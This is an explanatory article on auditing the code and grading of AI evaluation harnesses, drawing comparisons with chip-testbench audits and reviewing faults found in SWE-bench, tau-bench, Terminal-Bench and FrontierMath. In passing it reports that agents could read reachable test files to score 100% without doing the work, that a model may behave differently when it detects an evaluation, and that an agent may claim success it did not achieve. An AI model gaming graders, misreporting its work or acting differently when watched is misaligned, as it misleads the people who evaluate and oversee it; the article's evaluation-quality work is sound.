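# Auditing the Code and Test Design of AI Evaluation Harnesses

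## What an evaluation harness does and what an audit of it examines

An evaluation harness is software that tests an AI system on a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of tasks with rules for grading them. The harness loads the tasks, runs the system on each one, records what the system does, decides whether each attempt succeeded and computes a score. Developers and researchers use these scores to track progress and to choose between systems.

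An audit of an evaluation harness is a systematic examination of the software used to measure a model. The auditor reads the code, examines the inputs the harness supplies (its stimulus), tests the part that decides whether the model succeeded (the grader), and works out which situations the tasks reach (their coverage). Some audits follow a plan and end in a written report, while others are informal and leave only notes. Chip designers have done this kind of work for longer. They test a design in simulation before it is manufactured, and they audit the test software, called a testbench, as well as the design.

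The errors an audit can find are often large. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used a checklist to assess ten widely used benchmarks and found that seven had flaws in task set-up and seven had flaws in grading.

### One task from file to score

Many current evaluation harnesses test agents, each of which is a language model combined with a program that lets it use tools, such as a command line or a file editor, over many steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls that program the agent harness, or scaffold, and distinguishes it from the evaluation harness, which gives the agent tasks and grades the results. A score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and the same model may score differently with another scaffold.

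In a small invented task, an agent must write a program that reads a file of sales records and prints the total for each month. Harbor, a framework for running agents on tasks, would store this task as a directory. Harbor's *Overview* lists the contents: a written instruction, a configuration file, an environment definition, a folder of tests and a solution.

The configuration file sets the limits of the attempt. In the sample file in Harbor's *Task Structure*, the agent gets 120 seconds, the grader gets another 120, and the machine has one processor and 2,048 megabytes of memory. These settings are part of the test. An agent that needs 130 seconds to write a correct sales program fails, and the final score doesn't distinguish that failure from an inability to program.

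The harness uses the environment definition to build a sandbox, an isolated machine where the agent can work without affecting anything else. For the sales task, the definition supplies the file of records and a programming language, so the machine starts in a known state. The harness then gives the agent the instruction as its prompt. The agent issues commands, receives their output and writes files until it stops or the time runs out.

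This stage produces a trajectory (the recorded sequence of the agent's messages, actions and tool results) and a final sandbox state, which Anthropic calls the outcome. The agent's messages may not match the outcome. For example, a flight-booking agent may end by saying that the flight is booked when the airline's database contains no reservation. A grader that reads only that message will mark the failed attempt as a pass.

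The grader takes the final state and the folder of tests and produces a number. For the sales task, the test script might run the agent's program on a second file of records and compare the printed totals with known ones. Harbor's sample script writes a 1 to a reward file if the test command ends without an error, and a 0 otherwise. The harness reads the file and combines the rewards from all tasks into the score.

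The test script runs in the sandbox where the agent has just been working, so whatever the agent left there can affect the grading. It also matters when the tests are copied into the sandbox, because an agent that begins work with the tests already on the disk can read them. Harbor, whose format is a revision of the one used by Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, copies the tests in at run time. Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench* identifies the older mistake that this prevents, which was to copy the tests into the container image from which the sandbox starts.

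The solution folder holds a reference solution for checking the task, not for scoring models. An "Oracle" agent copies this solution into the sandbox and runs it in place of an AI system. If the grader rejects it, either the solution or the grader is wrong. The folder is optional in Harbor's format, and a task without one cannot be checked this way.

### The same parts in a chip testbench

Most of these parts have a counterpart in chip verification. The industry's standard method for building testbenches is the Universal Verification Methodology (UVM), a set of conventions and a code library from the standards body Accellera. The first two columns below follow the definitions in Accellera's *UVM Users Guide 1.2*. A transaction is one unit of traffic with the design, such as a single read or write.

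| Testbench part | What it does | Counterpart in an AI harness |
|---|---|---|
| Design under test | The chip design, running in simulation | The agent: a model and its scaffold |
| Stimulus generator (sequences, sequencer and driver) | Produces transactions and applies them to the design's pins | The task loader, which supplies the prompt and the sandbox |
| Monitor | Samples the design's interface and converts the signals back into transactions | The recorder of the trajectory |
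| Scoreboard | Runs the inputs through a reference model and compares expected with actual output | The grader |
| Coverage collector | Counts which situations the tests have exercised | Often nothing beyond a category label on each task |

Chip makers came to audit testbenches because a faulty testbench can let a faulty design through to manufacture. Marshall notes in *Hardware Verification In An Open Source Context* that re-fabricating a chip has become significantly more expensive as manufacturing processes have shrunk. *Who's Watching the Watchmen* reports that testbench code is often much larger than the design code, and that engineers recognised that bugs in it are just as dangerous as bugs in the design. Drawing on their work with clients, Litterick, Bromley and colleagues report in *UVM Audit Tutorial* that many testbenches claim to follow best practice but do not stand up to scrutiny,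 with recurring faults that include poor stimulus, weak coverage and incomplete checks.

The scoreboard row leaves out a difference in where the expected results come from. A scoreboard with a reference model can compute the expected output for any legal input, so engineers can generate thousands of inputs and still check every response. A typical grader for a coding task contains expected results for only that task, so someone has to write new tests for each new task and could introduce new errors each time.

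### Task validity and outcome validity

People read a harness score as a measure of capability, the percentage of cases in which an agent can do a given kind of work. Zhu and colleagues split this inference into two if-and-only-if claims, both of which must hold.

- **Task validity:** an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability that the task targets.
- **Outcome validity:** the grader reports success if and only if the agent did the task.

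Let C mean that the agent has the capability, S that it did the task, and P that the grader reported a pass. Task validity is C ⇔ S and outcome validity is S ⇔ P. When both hold, the agent passes if and only if it has the capability. Each equivalence can fail in either direction, producing a false pass (a failure graded as success) or a false fail (a success graded as failure). When task validity fails, the verdict is wrong about the capability even if the grader applied its own rule correctly.

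A false pass occurs when an agent passes a task without the capability being tested. τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, deliberately includes some impossible requests, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should recognise that these are impossible and refuse. The benchmark counts such a task as a success if the environment stays unchanged, so an agent that returns empty responses also passes. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent like this passes 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent using GPT-4o, a capable model at the time, passes 35%.

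WebArena tests agents on websites, and rate limits on those websites stopped agents from completing tasks. The result is a false fail if the agent could otherwise have completed the task.

An agent can pass a task's tests without doing the task correctly. In SWE-bench Verified, agents repair reported faults in real software, and each repair is judged by unit tests, short programs that check one function at a time. These tests miss some wrong repairs. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Yu and colleagues, in which agents passed without a correct repair on 5.2% of the tasks. The invented sales task could have the same problem. If every month in the test file has sales, a program that crashes on a month without sales still passes.

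Tests can fail an agent that did the task correctly. Anthropic describes a fault, found in an audit of Terminal-Bench, in which a task asks for a script without naming the file path but the tests assume a particular one. An agent that saves a correct script somewhere else then fails.

A harness can also break after its release without anyone editing it. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary computer use, and some of its graders locate items on live web pages by their position in the page's code. Those websites changed, and Zhu and colleagues found 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's browser section broken. The broken tasks lowered one leading open-source agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points. An audit of a harness that relies on live websites is therefore valid only for the date of the audit.

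It is not always obvious which equivalence has failed. Zhu and colleagues present the idle agent on τ-bench as a failure of task validity, but their detailed findings list it under checks for outcome validity. Both readings are defensible. If "doing the task" means leaving the database unchanged, the grader is right and the task is too easy. If it means recognising that the ticket is non-refundable and declining, the idle agent never did the task and the grader is wrong. The choice mostly affects how to fix the benchmark, since the first reading calls for different tasks and the second for a grader that also checks what the agent told the customer.

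### What wrong verdicts do to a score

Suppose a harness has 100 tasks and an agent actually completes 50 of them. The grader passes 10% of the failures and fails 4% of the successes, which produces 5 false passes and 2 false fails. The harness counts the 48 remaining successes and the 5 false passes, so it reports a score of 53%.

The score is only three points too high, although the grader was wrong about seven tasks, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If the grader had failed 10% of the successes, the reported score would have been 45 + 5 = 50%, which matches the true figure even though ten verdicts would have been wrong.

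For a true success rate *s*, a share *a* of failures that pass and a share *b* of successes that fail, the formula is:

reported score = *s*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *s*)*a*

With the same error rates as before, an agent whose true rate is 10% scores 18.6%, and one whose true rate is 90% scores 87.4%, so a true gap of 80 points shrinks to 68.8. At a true rate of about 71%, the two kinds of error balance and the reported score is correct. Anyone who checked this harness by running a familiar agent of roughly that strength would get the expected score and wrongly conclude that the grader works.

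The formula also assumes that the harness's error rates are the same for every agent, but these can differ. For example, τ-bench has a rule that gives an idle agent credit for impossible tasks, but the rule makes no difference to an agent that refuses those tasks for the right reason. A single correction to the final scores therefore can't make the comparison between two such agents accurate, so the auditor has to look at individual verdicts.

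### Where the comparison with hardware is weakest

At OpenTitan, an open-source project that designs a security chip, engineers write a test plan listing the tests needed to verify every feature in the design specification. For some blocks, particularly those with cryptographic functions, they also use third-party C libraries as an independent source of right answers. One block scrambles secrets with a cipher called PRESENT, and according to OpenTitan's *OTP_CTRL DV document*, the scoreboard runs a C version of the same cipher. Any mismatch between the block's output and the scoreboard's points to a fault in the design, the scoreboard or the C code.

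Chip verification has its own weaknesses. Marshall counts specifying intended behaviour among the hardest problems in both hardware and software, because engineers have traditionally written specifications in ordinary language, which can be misread. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents who work on custom chips reported that the first manufactured version was a success, down from 14.4% in 2024. Siemens EDA sells verification tools, and its survey does not show that testbenches caused the failures, but the result casts doubt on the idea that hardware methods guarantee a correct chip.

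Still, nobody has even an imperfect specification of everything an AI agent should do. A reference solution is one acceptable answer among many, and another competent agent may write a different one. Unlike a scoreboard for a cipher, an evaluation harness may have to score a task where the right verdict is open to argument, even when the task comes with explicit rules. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The attempt failed under the benchmark's definition of success. Anthropic considers that the customer got a better result, though an airline might well disagree.

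AI systems are also stochastic, so the same agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next. Chip verification also relies heavily on randomness, but in the test inputs, where engineers control it. OpenTitan runs each randomised test with 100 different seeds, the numbers that determine a random generator's output, and reusing a seed on unchanged code reproduces the same inputs. An agent's variation comes from inside the system under test. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts at a task, which has a 0.75³, or about 42%, chance of succeeding three times in a row. One failed run by an agent is therefore weak evidence about either the agent or the harness, whereas a reference solution that fails even once is good evidence that the task is broken.

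Hardware and software testing also differ for economic reasons. In *Given that we spend little effort on testing, how should we test*, Luu draws on his experience in both fields to argue that software bugs are much easier to fix, so software teams reasonably spend less on testing. Hardware teams expect to catch every bad bug before release, and if one escapes, they hold a post-mortem on the test process. AI harnesses are software, and their developers can repair a grader the day after someone reports a fault in it, but the repair does not correct scores already published with the old grader.

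Finally, an AI system may respond to being tested. A model that detects signs of an evaluation in its prompt or sandbox might not behave as it would in ordinary use, and even an error-free grader would then be scoring unrepresentative behaviour. An agent can also interfere with the harness. Zhu and colleagues found that SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, left its test files within the agent's reach, so an agent could score 100% without completing a single job. The auditor of an AI harness therefore has to establish what the system under test can read and change. Auditors of chip testbenches seldom need to do this, because a simulated circuit cannot access the testbench's files.

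## Formal and ad hoc audits

Verilab, a chip-verification consultancy, sorts audits of test software by how they come about. In the UVM tutorial by Litterick and colleagues, a formal audit is a planned examination, typically at a milestone in a team's verification method. An ad hoc audit typically happens when an engineer joins a project. The tutorial also includes "stealth" audits, which the team did not invite. All three can follow the same stages, though an ad hoc auditor goes through some of them quickly.

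### The stages of a testbench audit

The auditor first checks whether the team has coding guidelines, whether engineers follow them, and whether automatic tools enforce them. The auditor also checks whether colleagues review each other's code and whether everyone uses version control and runs simulations in the same way. A team can do all of this and still write a poor testbench, so these checks mostly show how consistent the code is likely to be.

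The next step is code analysis, in which the auditor reads the code for known problem patterns. A text search can find some of these, but others take an expert to spot. For example, a scoreboard may check details of a chip's internal timing that the specification leaves open, and so reject a correct design whose timing differs.

Reading the code shows only what it appears to do, so the auditor also runs it. Litterick and colleagues pair claims that a team might make about its testbench with experiments that test them. For example, if the testbench has a setting that turns its checks off, the auditor uses it in a working simulation and compares the logs with those of a normal run. With the checks off, the stimulus should be identical and no check messages should appear. If the stimulus has changed, the checks were interfering with the inputs. Similarly, if a team claims that every task in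 its AI harness starts in a clean sandbox, an auditor could test that by running one task twice and comparing the starting files.

The auditor then looks for missing code. Litterick and colleagues expect a testbench to be able to inject errors into the traffic it sends, and to record that each check ran and passed. Without that record, a check that never ran looks the same in the log as one that found nothing wrong. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional-safety standard, requires this kind of record.

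The auditor records the findings in a report and writes an action plan, which depends on the auditor's position. The lead engineer on a new product family can plan to address everything. An engineer who joins a project with planned successors has to prioritise ruthlessly, and one who takes over a late project should change as little as possible and make the risks known. Litterick and colleagues warn against making many changes at once without a stable set of tests to rerun after each change, because nobody could tell whether a repair had broken something else.

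They recommend improving stimulus first, then checks, then coverage. That order suits a testbench, which exists to find bugs in a chip, because better stimulus finds more bugs. An AI harness exists to produce a score, and that score includes every wrong verdict, so its auditor has good reason to start with the grader.

### How to write up a finding

For each fault, Litterick and colleagues record the problem, what it indicates about the team's understanding, the solution, the effort needed to repair or live with it, and, where possible, a tip for finding evidence of it. The testbench column below summarizes one of their findings.

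The harness column uses a fault described in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The task is to change how pylint, a tool that checks Python programs, draws diagrams. The tests import a function, `get_annotation`, that the original programmer happened to create and the task description never mentions. OpenAI reports the fault and its origin, while the solution, effort and tip are one way to complete the entry.

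| Field | Testbench fault | AI harness fault |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Code reads values from a chip's register by bit position, so a change in the register's layout breaks it | Tests import a function that the task never names, so many correct repairs fail |
| Indicator | The team does not understand the register model, which gives each field a name | The team judges every repair with tests written for one particular repair |
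| Solution | Read each field by name | Test the program's behaviour, or state the function's name in the task |
| Effort | Straightforward | Small for one task; large for a whole benchmark, because someone must read every task |
| Tip | Search the code for explicit bit ranges | List the names that the tests import and look for any missing from both the task and the original code |

The indicator is the most useful field for planning further work. If a wrong bit range shows that a team doesn't understand the register model, the team has probably made the same error elsewhere. Likewise, the pylint fault is a reason to inspect every task whose tests came from an existing software project.

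Litterick and colleagues also want a report to be constructive and respectful, and to explain what the team can improve and how. One of their slides reads, "Verification engineers are people too!" The advice is practical because the people who wrote the code usually have to repair it.

### When an ad hoc audit is enough

The trigger and report rows below closely follow Litterick and colleagues. The independence and cost entries are inferences from how each kind of audit works.

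| | Formal audit | Ad hoc audit |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A milestone, or a request to assess code quality | An engineer joins a project or adopts a test suite |
| Scope | Set in advance, with the development process in detail | The parts the newcomer will depend on |
| Evidence | Code reading and experiments on working code | Mostly code reading, with experiments where estimates are unclear |
| Independence | Possible, if the auditor comes from outside | Limited, because the auditor is joining the team |
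| Report | A formal document, sometimes for a third party | Informal or private notes |
| Cost | Higher, and someone has to commission it | Lower, as part of learning the code |

An ad hoc audit is enough when the people who rely on the result can inspect the harness themselves and repair it easily. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, did this kind of audit when it adopted SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark with 731 public tasks. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the team found a few issues in Harbor, the framework that runs the tasks, during its first large runs and contributed fixes. Fixing the framework could not establish whether the tasks themselves were fair, and OpenAI later judged about 30% of them broken.

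A formal audit is worth the effort when outsiders will act on a score without seeing the code. This applies to most published benchmarks and to the internal tests that a developer uses to decide whether a model is safe to release.

The difficulty with a stealth audit is deciding what to do with the result, because the team may not be expecting one. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one writer describes auditing the whole SWE-bench Pro set uninvited. The writer judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable, reported this to the benchmark's code repository and got no reply.

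### Four formal audits of AI benchmarks

The checklist study by Zhu and colleagues covered ten benchmarks. OpenAI has audited two coding benchmarks that developers use to rank its models, SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and SWE-bench Pro in July 2026. It published the second audit in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. In June 2026, the research institute Epoch AI corrected its own benchmark of very hard mathematics problems and published the changes in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

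| | Zhu and colleagues | OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI, SWE-bench Pro | Epoch AI, FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Earlier reports of faults in single benchmarks | Scores were rising more slowly | Faults in SWE-bench Verified | An AI-assisted review flagged many problems |
| Scope | Ten benchmarks | 138 of 500 tasks | 731 tasks, 286 of them in depth | All 350 problems |
| Evidence | A checklist, with experiments to confirm faults | 64 runs of one model; at least six engineers per task | Model attempts; AI agents; five engineers per flagged task | AI flags, then human review |
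| Independence | Authors from universities, institutes and Amazon, which also develops models | A developer ranked on the benchmark | A developer ranked on the benchmark | The benchmark's owner, with OpenAI funding |
| Report | Paper, code and website | Article | Article | Changelog and new version |
| Cost | An experiment for each fault | At least 828 engineer reviews | 1,430 engineer reviews | At least a month of review |

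The Agentic Benchmark Checklist has three parts, covering task validity, outcome validity and reporting. Zhu and colleagues based it on 17 benchmarks that leading AI companies use or that won awards at academic conferences, on earlier reports of faults, and on their own experience of building benchmarks. They scored ten of the benchmarks, giving one point for each item satisfied. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had limitations in reporting. Eight came with no acknowledgment of weaknesses in their design or implementation.

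These totals describe ten popular, open-source benchmarks chosen to cover a range of capabilities, so they are not an estimate for benchmarks in general, and closed ones may be better or worse. The points also carry equal weight, so the flaw that let an agent score 100% on SWE-Lancer lowers the total by one point, the same as a missing note on how to interpret results. The experiments that measured how much each flaw changed a score are therefore more informative than the checklist totals.

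**SWE-bench Verified** itself came out of an audit. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and kept 500. By early 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks.

OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 independent runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any issue they raised. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults in the tests or the description. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation, as in the pylint task. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the description didn't mention. For example, one task was based on a code change that fixed three problems, and its tests cover all three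 although its description covers only one. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% figure (82 of 138 tasks) can't be applied to all 500 tasks, because OpenAI audited tasks that o3 failed, and those are much more likely to have unfair tests. By OpenAI's judgements, the share for the whole benchmark is at least 16.4% (82 of 500), which assumes that none of the other 362 tasks is faulty. Some of them may be, because a model that saw the original repair during training can pass an unfair test from memory, and OpenAI found signs that all the frontier models it tested had seen some of the tasks.

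OpenAI considered the 82 faulty tasks extremely difficult or impossible even for a very capable model. A model that solved every other task but none of these would score 83.6%, not far above the best published score at the time. This may partly explain why progress had slowed.

The selection also largely missed false passes, where a wrong repair passes the tests. An auditor who examines only the tasks that a model tends to fail will find mostly false fails, so finding false passes requires examining successes as well. According to Zhu and colleagues, false passes made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions on this benchmark incorrect.

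In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because it had found fewer and milder signs that models had memorised the benchmark's tasks. That finding gave little evidence about whether the tests were fair. By July, the best pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI had also examined the tests.

An automated filter read the tasks, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI then had AI agents investigate each flagged task and a researcher make the final judgement. The researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers examined each flagged task and formed their own view before reading the automated analysis. They found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between these two figures. Because people reviewed only the flagged tasks,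 neither count includes faults that the filter missed.

The unsolicited audit on LessWrong estimated that 15–24% of the benchmark's tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's higher counts also include tasks whose tests let incomplete repairs pass, which made up 4.1% of the benchmark in the agents' review and 9.4% in the engineers'. Without these tasks, OpenAI's two counts fall to roughly 23% and 25%, close to the top of the LessWrong range.

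**FrontierMath.** In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a human review would follow. A month later, Epoch AI released a second version with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed. These 147 problems were 42% of the original 350, a larger share than the AI-assisted review had flagged.

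According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), models rank in a similar order on the new version, but their scores are all higher. This is the expected effect of correcting wrong answer keys. When a key is wrong, correct answers are marked wrong, and incorrect answers almost never match the key because it is hard to guess. If such errors affect all models equally, they lower every score by the same proportion and do not change the ranking.

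### Who should do the audit

A developer that audits a benchmark on which it competes has a stake in the result. If the tests reject correct work, the developer's own scores have been too low. If everyone abandons the benchmark, nobody can use it to show that a rival is ahead. OpenAI also decided what counted as broken in both of its audits and trained the engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Pro.

A model's developer can have evidence that nobody else has. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 passed, and OpenAI could see from the model's reasoning that it recalled the parameter from around version 4.1 of the software. An outsider who saw only the passing result would have taken it as evidence that the model could repair the code.

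There are reasons to believe OpenAI's main conclusions despite its stake in the results. Its contamination findings implicated its own model as well as Anthropic's and Google's, and it publicly withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had also lost confidence in the benchmark and dropped it from its coding index in mid-June, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The exact percentages are less trustworthy than these conclusions because they depend on where the reviewers drew the line between a hard task and an unfair one. Outside engineers could check that judgment by reviewing a random sample of tasks, including some that OpenAI considered sound.

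An organisation that audits its own benchmark has a different interest, because every error it reports is partly its own. Epoch AI had little to gain by exaggerating the faults in FrontierMath, but it has ties to the companies it ranks. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Google commissioned the work in Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, with Epoch keeping editorial control. Disclosure lets readers take these ties into account.

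*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a general case for third-party auditors. It concerns the safety and security practices of AI companies, but much of its argument also applies to benchmarks. Outsiders have reason to doubt companies that check their own work. Publishing everything would not fully solve this, because some details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. An independent auditor can examine the confidential material and publish a conclusion. For a benchmark, that material would include private tasks, reference solutions and full trajectories.

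To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between industry and audit jobs. They also want alternatives to the usual practice of having the audited company pay the auditor. Because AI systems change constantly, they argue that auditors should state the conditions under which a finding holds, and that the finding should lapse when those conditions are no longer met.

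These audits take money and time, and there are not enough qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise or fall behind the industry. Each additional person who sees private benchmark tasks could also leak them into training data. A full outside audit is probably too expensive for most benchmarks. It would be cheaper for the developer or owner to do the main review and publish a verdict for each task, with an outside auditor checking a sample.

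### Repair, removal and new versions

A benchmark's owner can repair a faulty task, remove it or retire the whole benchmark. Epoch AI repaired most of the faulty problems in FrontierMath. It removed only 5 of 128 in the first three tiers but 7 of 19 in Tier 4, which contains research-level mathematics, perhaps because problems at that level are harder to repair. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. This was a stronger remedy than repairing the tests, which would not have removed the answers that models had already learned.

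A flaw does less harm when people know about it and how much it affects scores. Where a flaw is impractical to remove, Zhu and colleagues recommend that the owner document it and estimate its effect, for instance by examining a sample of tasks.

A repaired benchmark is a different test and needs a new version number. FrontierMath's early history shows why. OpenAI claimed in December 2024 that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems, but Epoch AI measured about 10% in April 2025, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. OpenAI had tested a prerelease version of the model, and the set of problems had since changed, so the two scores alone could not show how much of the gap came from each difference. For the 2026 correction, Epoch published a dated changelog and kept the first version available.

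The owner then has to rescore the models. If the repair changed only an answer key or a test, the owner can regrade the saved answers. If it changed the task description or the sandbox, every model has to attempt the task again, and some older models may no longer be available. Running a few models on both versions at least lets readers relate old scores to new ones.

That works best when the model and its settings stay fixed. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post that collects figures from secondary leaderboards, puts GPT-5.5 at about 35% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one, and attributes most of the rise to the corrections. On a set of this size, that rise means about 13 more problems solved. Epoch corrected only 12 problems in that tier, so the corrections would not quite explain the whole rise even if the model had gained all 12. Differences in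 settings or ordinary variation between runs probably contributed too, but the figures are too uncertain to say more.

Removing tasks can also change the ranking. Suppose two models each pass 400 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The first passes none of the 82 faulty tasks, and the second passes 31, the number of nearly impossible tasks that OpenAI says GPT-5.2 solved. With the 82 removed, the first scores 400/418, or 95.7%, and the second scores 369/418, or 88.3%. Models can be rescored this way only if the harness saved their results on each task.

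An audit before release avoids this problem because no published scores need correcting. Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, during its development. The resulting repairs removed an overestimate of 33 percentage points, and cybersecurity experts confirmed the result.

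## Reading the harness code

The simplest way to read a harness is to follow one task through it, from the file that stores the task to the line that computes the score. The auditor can compare the input and output at each step. Most of this code serves every task, so one error can affect many verdicts. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of 34 tasks from a draft of Harbor-Index, a collection that draws on 29 benchmarks. Two bugs in shared grading code affected 13 of the tasks. One ran the agent's program twice, and the other mishandled special characters.

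### A reading order that follows the data

The effects in this table are inferences from how each fault works, and a particular harness may behave differently.

| Step | Typical fault | Usual effect on the score | What to search for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task loading and selection | A leftover limit or filter skips some tasks | Up if the skipped tasks are hard, down if they are easy | `limit`, `filter`, slices such as `[:50]`, any random sampling |
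| Prompt assembly | The prompt omits a condition that the grader checks | Down | The template, and one complete prompt |
| Environment setup | Files from an earlier task remain, or a package has changed version | Usually down; up if the files contain answers | `latest`, install commands without version numbers, a sandbox that the code creates outside the task loop |
| Tool calls and timeouts | A failed API call counts as a wrong answer | Down | `timeout`, `retry`, `except` |
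| Answer extraction | The code expects a format that the prompt never requested | Down | Regular expressions, `split`, `strip` |
| Aggregation | Crashed runs disappear from the total | Usually up | `continue`, `dropna`, `len(results)` |

At the loading step, the auditor compares the number of tasks in the file with the number the harness attempts. A developer may have limited a trial run to 50 tasks and left the limit in the code. The auditor also checks which version of the benchmark the harness loads, because a harness that downloads the newest version may run different tasks from month to month. Buchanan and colleagues recommend numbered releases that identify each task by a digest, a short code that changes whenever the task's files do.

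The template in the code is only part of what the agent receives, so the auditor should print a complete prompt and compare it with what the grader checks. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent had to speed up a database query, but the grader also required the database file to stay identical byte for byte, which wasn't in the instruction. Zhu and colleagues note that the prompt in MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning tasks, omits the Python and PyTorch versions, so an agent may write code for the wrong ones.

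A prompt can also favour one kind of agent. In its corrected version of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the AI company Z.ai told agents on five tasks that they could not process images and should not open them directly. This warning suits a text-only model, but it stops a model that can read images from using that ability. Buchanan and colleagues left such changes out of their corrected version, Terminal-Bench 2.1, so that every agent gets the same task.

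Z.ai's other corrections included adding a missing system utility, without which one scaffold crashed, and limiting the number of processor cores visible to a task that kept running out of memory. According to Z.ai, the environment repairs alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

Resource limits also need auditing. Contributors to Terminal-Bench 2.0 set time, memory and processor limits for their tasks from their own experience, and some were too tight even for the reference solution. For version 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues generally raised such limits to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and grader needed. This rule is easy to audit, although it doesn't account for agents that use a correct but slower method.

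Even with the new limits, more than half of the failed attempts ran out of time. The share was 68% with Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold and 18% with Google's Gemini CLI, partly because the two ran different models. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher with OpenAI's Codex scaffold than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's baseline scaffold. That gap closed when Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as much time, so it mostly reflected speed.

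At the extraction step, the code must find the answer in the agent's output. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, the code for MATH, a set of mathematics problems, assumes that an answer starts with "Answer:". They cite an analysis by Kydlíček and Gandenberger in which hidden assumptions about format lowered measured performance by 5.3%. Stating the format in the prompt fixes this. It is then fair to mark down an agent that ignores the format, because it has failed to follow an instruction.

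### Faults that a clean run hides

Harness developers write code that catches errors so that one failed task doesn't stop an expensive evaluation of several hundred. That code has to substitute something for the failed task's missing verdict. The run then ends without an error message and prints a score that includes the substitute.

An API error often turns into an empty answer, which the grader marks wrong. WebArena doesn't handle errors that occur when one of its websites becomes unavailable. GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, supplies no harness for handling such errors, so its users may each handle them differently. Zhu and colleagues recommend that a harness detect the interruption and end the evaluation, so that users know what happened.

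*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) examines issue reports about agent software. In one case, the model runs a valid command and the scaffold waits for an end-of-file signal that never arrives, leaving the agent stuck in a "working" state. An evaluation harness would probably record this as a timeout by the agent. In one category of bug, 18 of 20 cases produced silent errors. The true share may be higher, because the study relies on reports and therefore misses silent errors that nobody noticed.

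Harnesses handle timeouts in at least three ways: some count them as failures, some grade whatever the agent had done by then, and some drop the attempt. Terminal-Bench grades the work, and Buchanan and colleagues found that 11.8% of its timed-out attempts pass. An agent may have completed the task and still been checking its work when time ran out. Any of these rules might be defensible, but the auditor has to find out which one the code applies and whether the documentation matches.

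Dropping attempts from a score changes its denominator. In their analysis of how agents fail, Buchanan and colleagues excluded crashes and other infrastructure errors, which made up roughly 27% of all attempts. They disclose this, and the exclusion keeps infrastructure trouble separate from agent behaviour. In a headline score, an exclusion that large could cause a large error. If 270 of 1,000 attempts crash and 365 of the other 730 pass, the score is 50% without the crashed attempts and 36.5% if they count as failures. If every crashed attempt would have passed, it is 63.5%. The 50% figure is right only if crashed attempts would have passed as often as the rest, which is doubtful because a task that needs a lot of memory may be both harder and more likely to crash.

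State left over from an earlier task can raise or lower the score. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) lists shared state, caches and exhausted resources among the silent causes of misleading agent scores, because they make one attempt depend on another. In BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, the harness neither opens the database in read-only mode nor restores it between runs, so a query that changes a table would change the data for every later task. Zhu and colleagues identified this risk but did not measure how often it happens.

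Unpinned library versions are harder to recognise as a scoring fault, because they often cause an obvious crash rather than a wrong score. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied 31 language model safety benchmarks, some of which use OpenAI's Python library without specifying a version. Version 1.0 of that library broke older code, so researchers who wanted to run such a benchmark had to repair it themselves, and each could do so differently. Someone reading two papers that used the same benchmark can't tell whether the results came from the same version of its code.

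### A constructed harness with four faults

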